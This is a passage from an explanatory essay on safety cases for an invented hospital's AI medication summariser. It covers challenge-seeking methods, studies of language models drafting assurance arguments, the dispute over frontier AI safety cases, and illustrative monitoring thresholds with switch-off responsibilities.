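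Hawkins demonstrates this on an infusion pump. The hazard log listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A search for challenges found evidence from earlier pumps that patients could be allergic to the materials, so that hazard was added to the log and a matching claim to the argument. Another challenge was that users might modify the pump, and the developers rebutted it with tests showing that the pump was tamper-proof. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of defeated challenges so that later readers can see what was considered. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's current *GSN Community Standard* (2021) includes a way to draw such challenges alongside the claims.

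Starting the argument early addresses Leveson's objection about timing. Before choosing a detector, the invented hospital can check whether flags will arrive before the anaesthetist has settled the plan, and require a faster detector if they won't. If it discovers the delay only after signing the contract, it will be tempted to explain it away.

It is less clear how well the method prevents confirmation bias. The people who write the argument are the first to look for flaws in it, and they may miss the same things they missed while writing. Independent review should help, as should the counter-cases that *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends, in which somebody argues for the opposite conclusion. The hospital could ask a sceptical anaesthetist to write the best two-page argument that the summariser will injure someone this year.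 Hawkins tried his method only on a simplified example, and leaves trials with more complex systems and independent developers to future work. He does not report whether teams that use it find more real faults.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Writing a safety case takes a lot of skilled time, so people may want a language model to draft it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), looked for evidence that this works. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a study of how well the models performed.

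Some of these studies quizzed models about notation, such as how many kinds of element a diagram can have. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals online. Six works tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of those that people had found. But the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what a real safety case needs. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had shown that models' abilities extend to full safety arguments.

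Much stronger models have since replaced the ones those studies used, so the scores are out of date. Better models don't remove the other objection, though. Checking an argument that a model has written is a different task from writing one, and Graydon and Lehman point out that nobody knows how well people do it. The hard part of writing a safety case is the thinking, so they doubt that saving some typing is worth much.

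In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, prepared with Rushby, Bloomfield (2025) is more open to the idea. He says some people produce good cases because they struggle and others despite struggling, so automation would remove something valuable from the first group's work and a burden from the second's. He expects that engineers will have to justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it.

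A model that drafts defeaters can leave out the most important one, and the list will still look complete. The hospital should therefore write its own list first and then ask a model for additions. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes a few minutes, which is worthwhile because a good one could expose a serious gap. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing such tools with a cheaper alternative, giving people a checklist of common defeaters.

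### The dispute over frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also adopted safety cases, but safety engineers disagree with parts of their approach. Feakins and colleagues argue that this newer work uses the name but leaves out much of the method. It concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release, while established practice begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They write that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when tested. They also criticise a published template that presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but gives no argument connecting the two.

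They mainly argue that the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation gives no reason to trust frontier AI safety cases that don't use those industries' techniques. Early papers on frontier AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, appeal to the use of safety cases in those industries.

In the newer work, Clymer and colleagues say their framework could extend to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both answers but find them insufficient. They also accept that some of the differences may arise because advanced AI is new. Developers can't explain most of a language model's behaviour by pointing to a design decision, as an engineer can for the shape of a turbine blade, so the argument has to rely more on testing.

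They are less convincing about "risk cases", which Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing alongside safety cases. They object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But a reviewer might still learn something from reading the opposing argument.

The invented hospital is much like these developers, because it bought its model and can't describe how the supplier trained it. It can still cite its own design decisions, such as withholding flagged summaries and checking the prescription list with a simple rule. By the standard of Feakins and colleagues, these decisions make its case stronger than a good test score alone would.

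### Keep the case valid

Some claims in the hospital's arguments, such as the claim that staff will answer flags promptly next winter, can't have full evidence until the tool is in use. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes marking each point where the argument depends on how people operate the system, and writing a separate, linked argument for it. The manager of the pre-assessment clinic can then keep the claims about flags up to date without following the statistics of the detector's test.

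Each of these claims needs a measurement, a threshold and an action agreed in advance. The thresholds below are the author's illustration for the invented hospital:

| What to monitor | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Bleomycin patients in the past 12 months | More than 130 | Review the low-exposure argument |
| | More than 200 (1 in 500 records) | Move bleomycin to the detection argument |
| Daily check with seeded omissions | Any miss | Stop relying on the detector until someone finds the cause |
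| Flags in a month (about 535 expected) | Fewer than 450 | Check that all documents reach the detector |
| Yearly audit of 1,000 unflagged summaries | One omitted blood thinner | Audit another 1,000 |
| | Two or more | Stop relying on the detector |
| Operations that began with an unanswered flag | Any | Investigate how the summary got through |
| Departments that open the summaries | Any new one | Block access until the safety case covers it |

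A threshold should rarely trigger by chance but should catch a real problem. If the detector meets its target, the yearly audit will find two or more omitted blood thinners only about once in 80 years. If its sensitivity has fallen to 90%, the audit has a 4% chance of finding fewer than two. The monthly flag count is a cruder check. It varies by about 23 by chance, so a fall below 450 almost certainly has another cause, but that cause could be an improvement in the summariser.

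Suppose the new cancer unit opens and the number of bleomycin patients rises from 100 a year to 400. The 12-month count passes 130 in just over a month and reaches 200 after four months. But a count is most useful for detecting changes that nobody announced. The hospital knew when the unit would open, so it should have reviewed the argument before then.

Hawkins says that a hospital may have to restrict or stop use of a system while it works out how a challenge affects the safety case. Here a nurse could reread the record of every patient the search finds. Rereading 400 patients' records would take about 67 hours a year and cost £2,700, so the hospital has no good reason to delay the rereading until the argument is revised.

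Without the low-exposure argument, the revised argument for bleomycin needs a detector, but the requirement is much less strict than for blood thinners. The detector can miss one omission in four, rather than only 1 in 300, and still reduce the expected harm from 0.4 a year to 0.1. The hospital could show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this requirement by testing it on 11 independent omissions and finding no misses, provided the omissions include the forms that really occur, such as letters that mention only "BEP".

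Stopping the tool altogether is harder. If the blood thinner detector fails its audit, staff have to go back to reading the records of 30,000 patients a year, which takes about 100 hours a week. A hospital that has reassigned the nurses who did this work will be under pressure to keep using the tool and call the audit result a fluke. The safety case should name who can switch the summariser off and who will read the records the next morning.
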